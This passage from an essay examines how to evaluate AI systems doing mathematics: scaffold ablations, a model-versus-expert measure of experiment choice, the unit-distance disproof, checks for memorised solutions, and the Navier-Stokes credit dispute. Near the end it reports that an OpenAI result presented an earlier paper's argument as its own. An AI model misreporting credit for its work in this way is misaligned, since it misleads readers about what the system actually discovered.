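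The team then gave the nine solved problems to the basic agent and to two intermediate versions. The basic agent solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, all four versions had high success rates on the easier problems but differed clearly on harder ones such as numbers 125 and 152. The comparison favoured the full agent because it included only problems that agent had already solved, which left out any that only the basic agent could solve.

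In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a simple loop with better tools for working in Lean. They compared their system, also called h1, with both versions of AlphaProof Nexus on five Erdős problems that all three systems had solved at least once.

| System | Success rate | Mean cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Basic AlphaProof Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
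| h1, one longer attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

Including failed attempts raises h1's cost to $138. On a sixth problem, number 125, the full AlphaProof Nexus kept its advantage, while all sixteen of h1's attempts ended because Lean timed out. The elaborate design may therefore still help on some hard problems, but one problem is not enough to show which part helps.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested a minimal agent on the same 492 conjectures. With Claude Opus 4.8 and at most $50 per conjecture, the agent settled 147, while AlphaProof Nexus settled 44. Both averaged about $10 per settled conjecture. This comparison changed both the agent and the model, as Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model in AlphaProof Nexus. A more controlled test on 100 of the conjectures kept the models fixed and gave the agent helpers, a persistent memory and a to-do list. These additions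 did not raise the success rate, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers.

A simple scaffold can still do a lot of searching. Some of h1's successes took as many as 1,123 rounds of work and reflection, or 95 hours, and each counted as one attempt. These experiments suggest that most of the guidance came from the model and the compiler's feedback, not from the evolutionary machinery. They don't show whether the model reasoned its way to a proof or tried many ideas until one compiled.

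### How these comparisons can mislead

A weak baseline makes the system under test look better. Goedel-Architect is a prover that plans a proof as a network of smaller results and assigns separate agents to them. According to Moalla and colleagues, its developers compared it with a simple loop that solved 54.5% of 200 competition problems with 32 attempts at each. Using the same model, h1 solved 598 of the full set of 672 problems (89.0%) with one long attempt at each, at an estimated average of $1.08 per problem attempted. Goedel-Architect's best result with that model was 597 problems, at $1.47 per problem attempted. The original baseline had made the planning look far more necessary than it was.

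A strong proposer can also make an ordinary search method look clever. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25 per problem to prove 66 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, whereas the newer GPT-5.6 Sol needed less than $9. A developer who introduced a new scaffold and a new model together could easily credit the scaffold with that saving. The choice of model can also determine whether a system solves any open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had $300 per problem to attempt 68 unsolved Erdős conjectures. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Two successes are too few to rank the models precisely, but they would have looked impressive as results for any scaffold.

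Removing a part can also make a system fail in ways unrelated to its reasoning. Moalla and colleagues tested another simple prover, AxProverBase, which has to name the libraries it needs at the top of each file. In 42.2% of its failed compilations, the compiler stopped at an invalid library name, so these failures can't be used to judge the mathematics. Their own system loads the whole library automatically. Removing that feature might sharply lower the success rate without changing the model's ability to find proofs.

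Parts can also substitute for one another. Removing any single search or inspection tool from h1 reduced the number of problems it solved on a test by at most four. Removing all of them lowered its score on 100 competition problems from 69 to 49. Someone who removed the tools only one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered much.

The opposite mistake is to treat the loss from removing each part as that part's share of the credit. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) removed four parts of a research agent, one at a time, and tested each version on six tasks. The full system scored 77.5 out of 100. The score fell by 13 points without the agent's memory, 37 without its rules for admitting results, 42 without the part that tries to refute candidates, and 56 without the part that decides when to explore or refine. These losses add up to 148 points, almost twice the full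 score, presumably because the parts depend on one another. The scale also exaggerates small differences, because on each task the best version receives 100 and the worst receives 0, however close their raw results were.

An evaluator can also remove the contributions people make to a system. In *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), an agent generated about 2,000 research ideas, and an expert selected 50 and added a few sentences of advice to each. The agent's experiments led to six findings that reviewers judged at least minimally sound and new. Without the expert's advice, the number fell by about a third, or roughly two findings, which is a small enough difference that it could be due to chance. Jansen and colleagues note that ablations of research agents are rare because the same plan produces different code on every run, which makes reliable comparisons expensive.

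### Comparing models with experts at choosing experiments

In most of these systems, the same model decides what to try and writes the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two jobs. A researcher, either a model or a human expert, described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The researcher could therefore be replaced without changing the programmer.

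Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run could use 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each as the baseline. The experts had paid time to read the relevant literature beforehand but could not use AI to choose experiments. Twenty models worked under the same limits, with six runs per task.

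The main measure is a multiplier that compares how much computation the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finished below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score, so an expert who passed that score after 10 hours gives a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25.

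Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3 on seven tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and refused one other task. The experts' score on the same seven was 2.25. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. The comparison favored the experts in one respect, because it set the model's average over six runs against the best expert attempt. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123, including salary.

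Since December 2025, the leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Final scores hide differences in direction because a poorly directed search can catch up if it has enough trials. In the blood-testing example, either the agent or the random four-pool program would almost certainly find a working design in 100,000 attempts, but the agent would need only a tenth as many attempts as the program on average. Even when scores differ, they can understate the gap. In Adamczewski's tests, each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, so an agent that scores 30% might need ten times the spending to match one that scores 40%.

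The result depends on what counts as a trial. Jaffe and Sherburn counted processor time, not the number of experiments. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as the 0.84 with the separate coder, but it used roughly three times as many training runs. If they had counted training runs, it would have looked much less efficient.

The budget also did not count the researcher's own thinking. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, and it often predicted numerical results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement. Opus 5.0 may have done some of its trial and error in its reasoning instead of by running experiments.

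Clear feedback probably provided some of the guidance too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked only on the original versions, so this is weak evidence about how models and people compare when progress is hard to measure.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Some tuned a known recipe, others combined or modified known methods, and none introduced a new component. The strongest submissions contained no non-obvious adaptation from another field. Opus 5.5 could therefore direct experiments more efficiently than the experts without the kind of cross-domain reasoning that would make a discovery surprising. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 20% tuned known recipes,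 72% combined known methods and 8% modified them. Choosing well among familiar methods may have been enough for both people and models on these tasks.

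## How many hints an expert would need: the unit-distance disproof

Unlike the strongest submissions in TasteVal, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 adapted methods from a distant field, using tools from algebraic number theory to answer a question about points in the plane. Nine mathematicians checked and shortened the proof, and Alon and colleagues published it with a comment from each of the nine. They differed on how hard the idea had been to find, and one of them, Timothy Gowers, suggested a way to measure that difficulty.

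### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n pairs, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with a spacing of 1/5. A point three steps across and four steps up is then exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5², and points well inside the grid have 12 neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/√m, the number of neighbours is the number of ways to write m as a sum of two squares, counting signs and order. Multiplying together different primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 gives good values of m:

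| m | Prime factors | Neighbours at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each new prime p doubles the number of neighbours. It also makes the grid finer, so the grid needs about p times as many points to keep the neighbours inside it. Because the primes keep getting larger, each doubling requires a larger increase in points than the one before. The number of pairs therefore grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. This is only slightly faster than n, since the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows.

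Erdős conjectured that the exponent falls towards 1 for every arrangement, and offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper bound, about n^(4/3), dated from 1984 and left plenty of room for a better arrangement.

### Replacing the Gaussian integers

Each grid point (a, b) can also be treated as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers. The prime 5 factorises into Gaussian integers as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, the step of length 1 in the example above. Each further prime that factorises this way adds a choice of which factor to put in the numerator, which is why the number of neighbours doubles.

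Gaussian integers belong to a number field of degree 2, meaning that two fractions specify any number in it. OpenAI's model used a sequence of fields whose degree keeps growing. In a field of high degree, a single prime can split into many factors, so it provides many choices. The model's proof used several primes, and the mathematician Will Sawin later saw that one, such as 101, is enough.

If each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by A and the number of neighbours per point by B, then after f increases there are A^f points with about B^f neighbours each. B^f is the same power of A^f for every f. Doubling the neighbours per point therefore no longer requires multiplying the number of points by ever larger factors, so the exponent in the number of unit distances stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

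This could fail because some combinations of factors don't correspond to any number in the field, or because the points become too thinly spread. Both problems remain manageable if a quantity called the root discriminant stays bounded as the degree grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that infinite towers of such fields exist, and other mathematicians had since used them to construct error-correcting codes and sphere packings. The resulting points form a grid in many dimensions, and keeping one complex coordinate of each point places them all in the plane.

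The improvement is small. The worked example in Alon and colleagues' version has an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. Sawin has since raised it to 1.014, according to OpenAI (2026). Understanding AI shows a similar construction with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while Erdős's square-grid method gives 7,632 with only 1,296 points. A system like AlphaEvolve that scored arrangements of about a thousand points would therefore probably have kept choosing the square grid. OpenAI's model may have searched a lot, but it had to search among ideas for a proof, and no simple score shows whether such an idea is getting closer to a proof.

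### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, listed what would have had to be true of a person who found this construction. A good mathematician would have had to:

1. spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture;
2. try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had always believed it;
3. think it worth spending a long time generalising the grid to other number fields;
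4. know enough class field theory, the subject that provides the towers, to see that existing results could finish the argument.

Few people would have met even two of these conditions. Bloom thought the model had met all four by combining great patience with wide knowledge of technical methods. He had become a little less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction.

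Sawin explained why someone who met the conditions could still have given up. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one new field and use more and more primes in it, as Erdős did. This gives the same bound as the Gaussian integers whichever field one chooses, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of fields. The construction works only if one instead keeps the primes fixed and changes the field.

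Jacob Tsimerman had come close to finding the disproof. Following a suggestion from Boris Alexeev, he looked for a counterexample that used many fields of limited degree, but didn't find one. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found this "very scary" because it often fails and makes it hard to keep any intuition about the calculation. The size of the primes, the size of the region and the amount of splitting all have to be chosen together. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise suggests that people would be unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some sign that it would work.

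Arul Shankar thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in some areas of number theory, he wrote, but using a tower of growing degree is much less common. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that if experts like the nine had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof.

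Both could be right. Wood's imaginary team has already been told to look for a counterexample, and having so many number theorists on it is a clue about which tools to try. The team may have been able to do the rest of the work, but Wood also wrote that without the model's proof nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble it.

### Difficulty measured in hints

Gowers's proposal makes this kind of comparison more exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gowers and colleagues at Cambridge have discussed a version for proofs, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", in which hints replace the program and an expert replaces the computer. The difficulty of a proof is then roughly the length in bits of the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it.

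To count the bits in a hint, Gowers imagines a book that gives every hint a code, with shorter codes for hints that are useful more often. An expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k codes of that length, so Gowers changes the measure to something like 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs after receiving the hint. A longer hint lowers this total if it saves enough work. With time in hours, a 5-bit hint that leaves 1,000 hours of work scores 1,032, while an 8-bit hint that leaves 200 hours scores 456.

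This formula counts each wrong hint as only one unit of time. Gowers accepts that it leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints and thinks one could adjust for that. Universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973, shows how large the adjustment could be. Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of k bits about 1/2^k of the total time. If some k-bit program finds and checks a solution in t steps, the whole search takes at most about 2^k × t steps. The two numbers are multiplied because the search keeps running useless programs, which can't be identified in advance.

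Suppose the right hint leaves 100 hours of work:

| Length of the hint sequence | Expert rejects each wrong hint in an hour (2^k + t) | Every hint gets the full 100 hours (2^k × t) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 132 hours | 3,200 hours |
| 20 bits | about 120 years | about 12,000 years |

A team could try all the 5-bit sequences in either case. With 20 bits, trial and error works only for someone with a great many helpers or a good sense of which hints to skip. So the longer the hint sequence, the less well plain search can explain a proof.

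For the unit distance problem, the first hint Gowers proposes is to look for a counterexample. This hint would take only one bit in the book, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers had worked on the problem a little and had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. It would have implied a related conjecture about how many different distances n points must determine, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved, and he expected a proof of the unit distance conjecture to follow eventually. He therefore argues that a surprising hint should count for more than its length.

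In information theory, a hint with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If an expert gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, a hint to look for a counterexample carries 4.3 bits.

Gowers's second hint is another generic move that leads the expert to generalise Erdős's construction. Sawin suggested the third, which is to try number fields of increasing degree while working with prime ideals of bounded norm (in effect, keeping the primes small). He thought this would allow substantial progress but might not reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers still had the impression that the hints would be fairly short in total, because much of what the proof needed was already in the literature.

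He gives no total in bits, but invented probabilities can show how to calculate one. Suppose an expert would choose to look for a counterexample one time in 20, then to generalise the grid one time in 8, and then to try fields of growing degree with small primes one time in 100. The expert would make all three choices one time in 16,000, so the hints are worth about 14 bits. Sawin's observation is a reason to set the last probability low, because the expert's own calculation would have made changing the field look pointless.

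Gowers guessed that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer sequence of hints, since it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He called this guess wild speculation.

### The effort behind the proof

According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced its proof in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the writing. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, the kind of search through problem lists that Daniel Litt described, but did not give the collection's size in its announcement.

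OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published the results as a chart. Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest token budget. At that rate, four attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success, so the original proof was not a rare accident. Repeated attempts account for only about 1 bit of the selection, but trial and error within each attempt could account for much more.

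Rybin estimated that the successful run cost less than $100. OpenAI released 120 pages of summarised reasoning. Rybin assumed that the full text was 20 times as long, or 2,400 pages, and contained at most 1 to 2 million tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the highest price Rybin knew of for running a model, the run would cost at most $100. At the price of GPT-5.5-Pro, it would cost $540.

The factor of 20 is a guess, and a factor of 100 would raise the limit to $500. The estimate also leaves out failed runs and the other problems on the list. If half the attempts at this problem fail and cost as much as the successes, the average cost per proof doubles.

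Even a rough token count limits how the model could have searched. The invented probabilities above give 16,000 combinations of hints. Splitting 2 million tokens equally among them would leave 125 tokens for each, about a short paragraph, so the model can't have examined that many in any depth. Shankar observed that it spent a large majority of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample, so it needed much less of a hint to try this than most experts would have. The prompt might also have encouraged it. Counting only the two later choices leaves 800 combinations, with 2,500 tokens for each. That is enough to try an idea briefly and drop it, which fits Shankar's account of the model's reasoning.

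Later results seem to have cost about as much. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, including them raises the figure to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. By comparison, a separate $100 run for every 20-bit hint sequence would cost about $105 million.

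### Counterexamples and proofs

When Gowers first heard about the result in a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, though he did not say that this had happened.

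By August more evidence seemed to point the same way. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noted that nearly all of the most famous problems solved by language models had been settled by counterexamples, including the Jacobian conjecture and two of OpenAI's results from that month. But he also showed that it can be unclear what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov's theorem says that every odd number beyond some number N is a sum of three primes. Formally, it asserts that such an N exists, so one could call N a counterexample to the claim that none exists, but nobody does because all the work in the proof concerns the primes.

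Whether people call an object a counterexample also depends on how much reason they had to believe the statement it disproves. One of the August results was the first non-sofic group. Gowers preferred to call it an example rather than a counterexample because he thought few experts had strongly believed that all groups were sofic.

OpenAI's October results look different from the famous cases. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%) and describe most of the results as general proofs.

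The model does more than find counterexamples, but it could still be better at finding them than at proving theorems. We would need to know how many of the roughly 4,000 problems have counterexamples to tell. If only 10% did, a 21% share of counterexamples among the results would mean that the model did better on those problems than on the rest, whereas if 40% did, the same share would mean that it did worse.

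Some of the autumn's most prominent results were also proofs. One of OpenAI's October papers proved in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. In November, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Gowers bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected, and these results support his prediction.

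In August, Gowers suggested that language models may instead be good at problems where the best method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. As evidence, he cited a common reaction among experts, who were amazed at first and then decided that a suitable person could have found the solution with "the right small hint". If he is right, the length of the hint sequence should be a better predictor of what AI can solve than whether the solution is a proof or a counterexample. A long proof can still have a short hint sequence if an expert could complete most of it from a plan. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

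### Hindsight and the choice of expert

People who have read a proof are poor judges of how many hints they would have needed. Sawin proposed the third hint after studying the model's solution, so he already knew which of many possible suggestions would work. Tsimerman warned that it is "always tempting" to call a finished proof obvious. The experts whose reactions Gowers cites also described a small hint only after they had seen where it led.

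The number of hints needed also depends on the expert. Gowers needed to be told to look for a counterexample, while Tsimerman was already looking for one and had considered fields of growing degree. Tsimerman lacked a reason to believe that this would be worth the effort, and hearing that a counterexample existed might have been enough. A specialist in combinatorics who knew no class field theory might have failed even with all three hints.

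A fairer test would give hints one at a time to experts who had not seen the proof, and record after which hint each expert could finish it. Each expert could take part only once per proof, and the organisers would have to recruit them before the result became public. An evaluator could test a model more easily, as with the hint about error-correcting codes in the blood-testing example, but a model might need very different hints from those a person needs.

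Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint, according to Understanding AI. GPT-5.5 could evidently do most of the technical work once it had a direction. But the answer was already public, so Ma could use it to choose the hint. Nobody can calculate how many bits the hint supplied without knowing how often the model succeeds with no hint.

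## Checking whether the link was already known

A remembered solution can look like reasoning if it appears on the first attempt, or like search if the model learned it so weakly that it recalls it correctly only once in a hundred attempts. An evaluator therefore has to rule out recall before success rates or hint counts mean much. This applies even to open problems, because many of the Erdős problems were open only in the sense that the people working on them didn't know of an existing solution.

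### Solutions that people had forgotten

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT for checking the literature. He entered an Erdős problem, and ChatGPT pointed him to a reference. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems. This was true, but people could easily think it meant that the model had solved them.

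A reader of those ChatGPT sessions could at least see that the model was citing other people's work. Problem 333 was more confusing because the model gave a proof without a reference. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted what he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine reports that another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The model may have absorbed the 1977 argument in training or worked out its own, and the older paper doesn't show which.

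Terence Tao started a public page that tracks AI contributions to these problems and separates new solutions from ones that AI found in the literature. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly through improved literature search. Some solutions do not fit a single label. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Tao called the solution "more or less" autonomous and knew of no earlier proof, but added that people had found similar results with similar methods.

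### A method that specialists had not tried

Problem 1196 is a better candidate for a new link. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it, which gives about 0.91 for that example. Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022 that the set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Erdős also guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this too, but got stuck.

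In April 2026, Price, who did not know the problem's history, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro, and a single prompt produced a proof. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes the proof's main step as a formula well known in related areas but never applied to this kind of question. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that earlier attempts had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability. The model kept the original formulation, though Tao thought its proof implicitly revealed a new link between whole numbers and probability.

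Tao and Lichtman were the main judges of what was new. They were well placed to recognise an old method because Lichtman had worked on the problem himself and Tao knew how others had approached it. They also went on to co-write a paper on the result with Price, Barreto and others, so they had some stake in its importance. Daniel Litt, who was less impressed by AI's other results on Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

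Their judgement makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the whole proof, but the proof may still have been easy to find. Tao said that everyone who had looked at the problem had made "a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than expected. In Gowers's terms, the hint sequence may have been short. Price was also trying Erdős problems casually, so we can't tell from this single prompt how many other problems the model failed to solve.

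### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

An agent can also start from somebody else's unfinished approach. This possibility led to a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official statement has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that blow-up never happens, while C and D require an example in which it does and allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid.

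Most specialists left the force out, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa built their approach around it. They combined an infinite sequence of solutions, which they called layers, into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but their force wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the remaining hurdle was to make it smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up the approach about a year before the dispute, with help from language models.

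The following dates come from Quanta's article, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They have a proof checked in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
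| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two of the prize problems have fallen, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | The agents finish a proof of version C, about 88 hours after the first of them started |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the Euler work and a statement about the dispute |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

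Buckmaster alleged that news of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI, whose team then concentrated on the external force. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

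OpenAI acknowledged the rumour but said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It had given all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents also solved the Euler problem without external force, and OpenAI said it moved more agents to Navier–Stokes because of this success. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team, said he was surprised to learn in a call with Buckmaster that the pair had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

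OpenAI first wrote that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project. Outsiders cannot check either statement without OpenAI's records.

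They can compare the proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI said the proofs differed significantly. In November, Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), a readable account of OpenAI's construction, gave a more detailed comparison. The earlier constructions, including Buckmaster and Alpöge's, use the flow built so far to amplify each successively finer layer. OpenAI's construction begins with a collapsing vortex that doesn't quite satisfy the equations. It adds short pulses whose average effect supplies the missing momentum, then makes repeated corrections until the leftover force is smooth. Lei and Ren also list older methods that use rapid oscillations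 to produce a required average effect.

The two lines of work therefore share the external force more clearly than they share a mechanism. Choosing among four versions of the problem takes only 2 bits of information, and OpenAI had the resources to try all four, so a tip to use the force would have saved it little searching. A draft showing how to make the force smooth could have helped far more, but Lei and Ren's comparison provides little evidence that the agents followed one.

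The agents may still have drawn part of their approach from human work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier results were public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta reported that both teams relied heavily on those results, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. According to ThePrint, Tao said that Buckmaster and Alpöge's methods had a strong chance of solving the full problem. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, an evaluator who credited the agents with every step from the problem statement to the proof would overstate what they had done.

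### Old ingredients in a new combination

Calling a result old because all its parts are old would be just as misleading. Ten thousand known methods form about 50 million pairs, and nobody has tried most of those pairs. The unit distance disproof used tools that number theorists had known for decades. The new part can be the choice of tools, the way they are combined, or the changes needed to make them work.

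Two of OpenAI's August results show the difference between combining ideas and reusing an argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step towards the first non-sofic group combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The other result, a better estimate of how tightly spheres can pack in high dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. The estimate was new, but an evaluator should not credit the model with finding that argument.

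In the blood-testing example, the evaluator would search separately for the finished pooling table, for a paper that applies error-correcting codes to pooled samples, and for the codes themselves. If the evaluator finds only the codes, the agent still had to connect them to blood samples and adapt them. If the evaluator finds the paper, the agent may have recalled the connection, though it might still have adapted the codes itself.

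### How far the checks reach

A literature search can show that a result was already known, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the result is new. Google's Gemini, for example, found that Erdős problem 1089 had been solved unknowingly in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. A search for the problem's name would have missed it. Language models are better at finding results described under different names, but they can miss them too.

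An old solution may exist even when a search finds none. In DeepMind's January 2026 run, nine of the 13 problems with solutions turned out to have old ones. Suppose an evaluator uses that proportion as the starting probability that an old solution exists, and a search finds such a solution 80% of the time when there is one. After one search that finds nothing, there is still a 31% chance that an old solution exists. A second, independent search that also finds nothing would reduce this to about 8%. Searches by two language models trained on much the same texts are not fully independent, so the real reduction would be smaller.

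Searching the training data is more direct, because a solution in an obscure paper matters less if the model never saw that paper. Companies rarely publish the training data of their leading models, so outsiders usually can't search it. Even with full access, a search for matching phrases would miss a proof in another language or notation. A match would show that the model could have learned the solution, but not that it used it.

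Another check is to compare a solution's date with the model's training cutoff. According to Epoch AI (2026), the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* were all open in August 2026, and people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was in June, so none of them could have learned these new solutions in training. They could still have learned an older solution that everyone had overlooked, or read a new one if they had internet access. A cutoff is also of little use for a system like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, which could read stored web pages and switched to a further-trained model during the work.

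Testing AI agents on new questions reduces the risk of overlooking an existing solution. For First Proof, a test held in February 2026, specialists supplied questions from their own unpublished work, so that only they knew the answers. Castelvecchi reports that people checked some of the AI-generated solutions by hand, but that in May it was still unclear whether others were correct. Keeping the answers secret prevents a model from learning those particular proofs, but someone may still have published an equivalent result, and the techniques may well be in the literature.

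The strictest check would be to train a model only on texts from before a known discovery and test whether it can make that discovery. For Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, the texts would have to predate 1986. A model trained on so much less material would probably be weaker, so a failure would be weak evidence that models can't reason across domains. A success could also be misleading if the texts included later notes, or if the people who wrote the prompt were influenced by knowing the answer.

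For recent discoveries, the evaluator can use an existing model instead. GPT-5.4 Pro was available in April 2026, so the original version can't have learned the unit distance disproof that OpenAI announced in May. The evaluator could give it the problem many times without internet access or hints. Xiao Ma's trial with GPT-5.5 was similar but included a hint.

Even if an evaluator could be certain that nobody had published a link, the agent might have found it by trying one method after another. The user might also have suggested it, or the model might have learned it from a private draft. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro may have found the proof of problem 1196 by recognising why the formula suited primitive sets, or by running through familiar formulas in its reasoning until one worked.

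## What the logs of agents show

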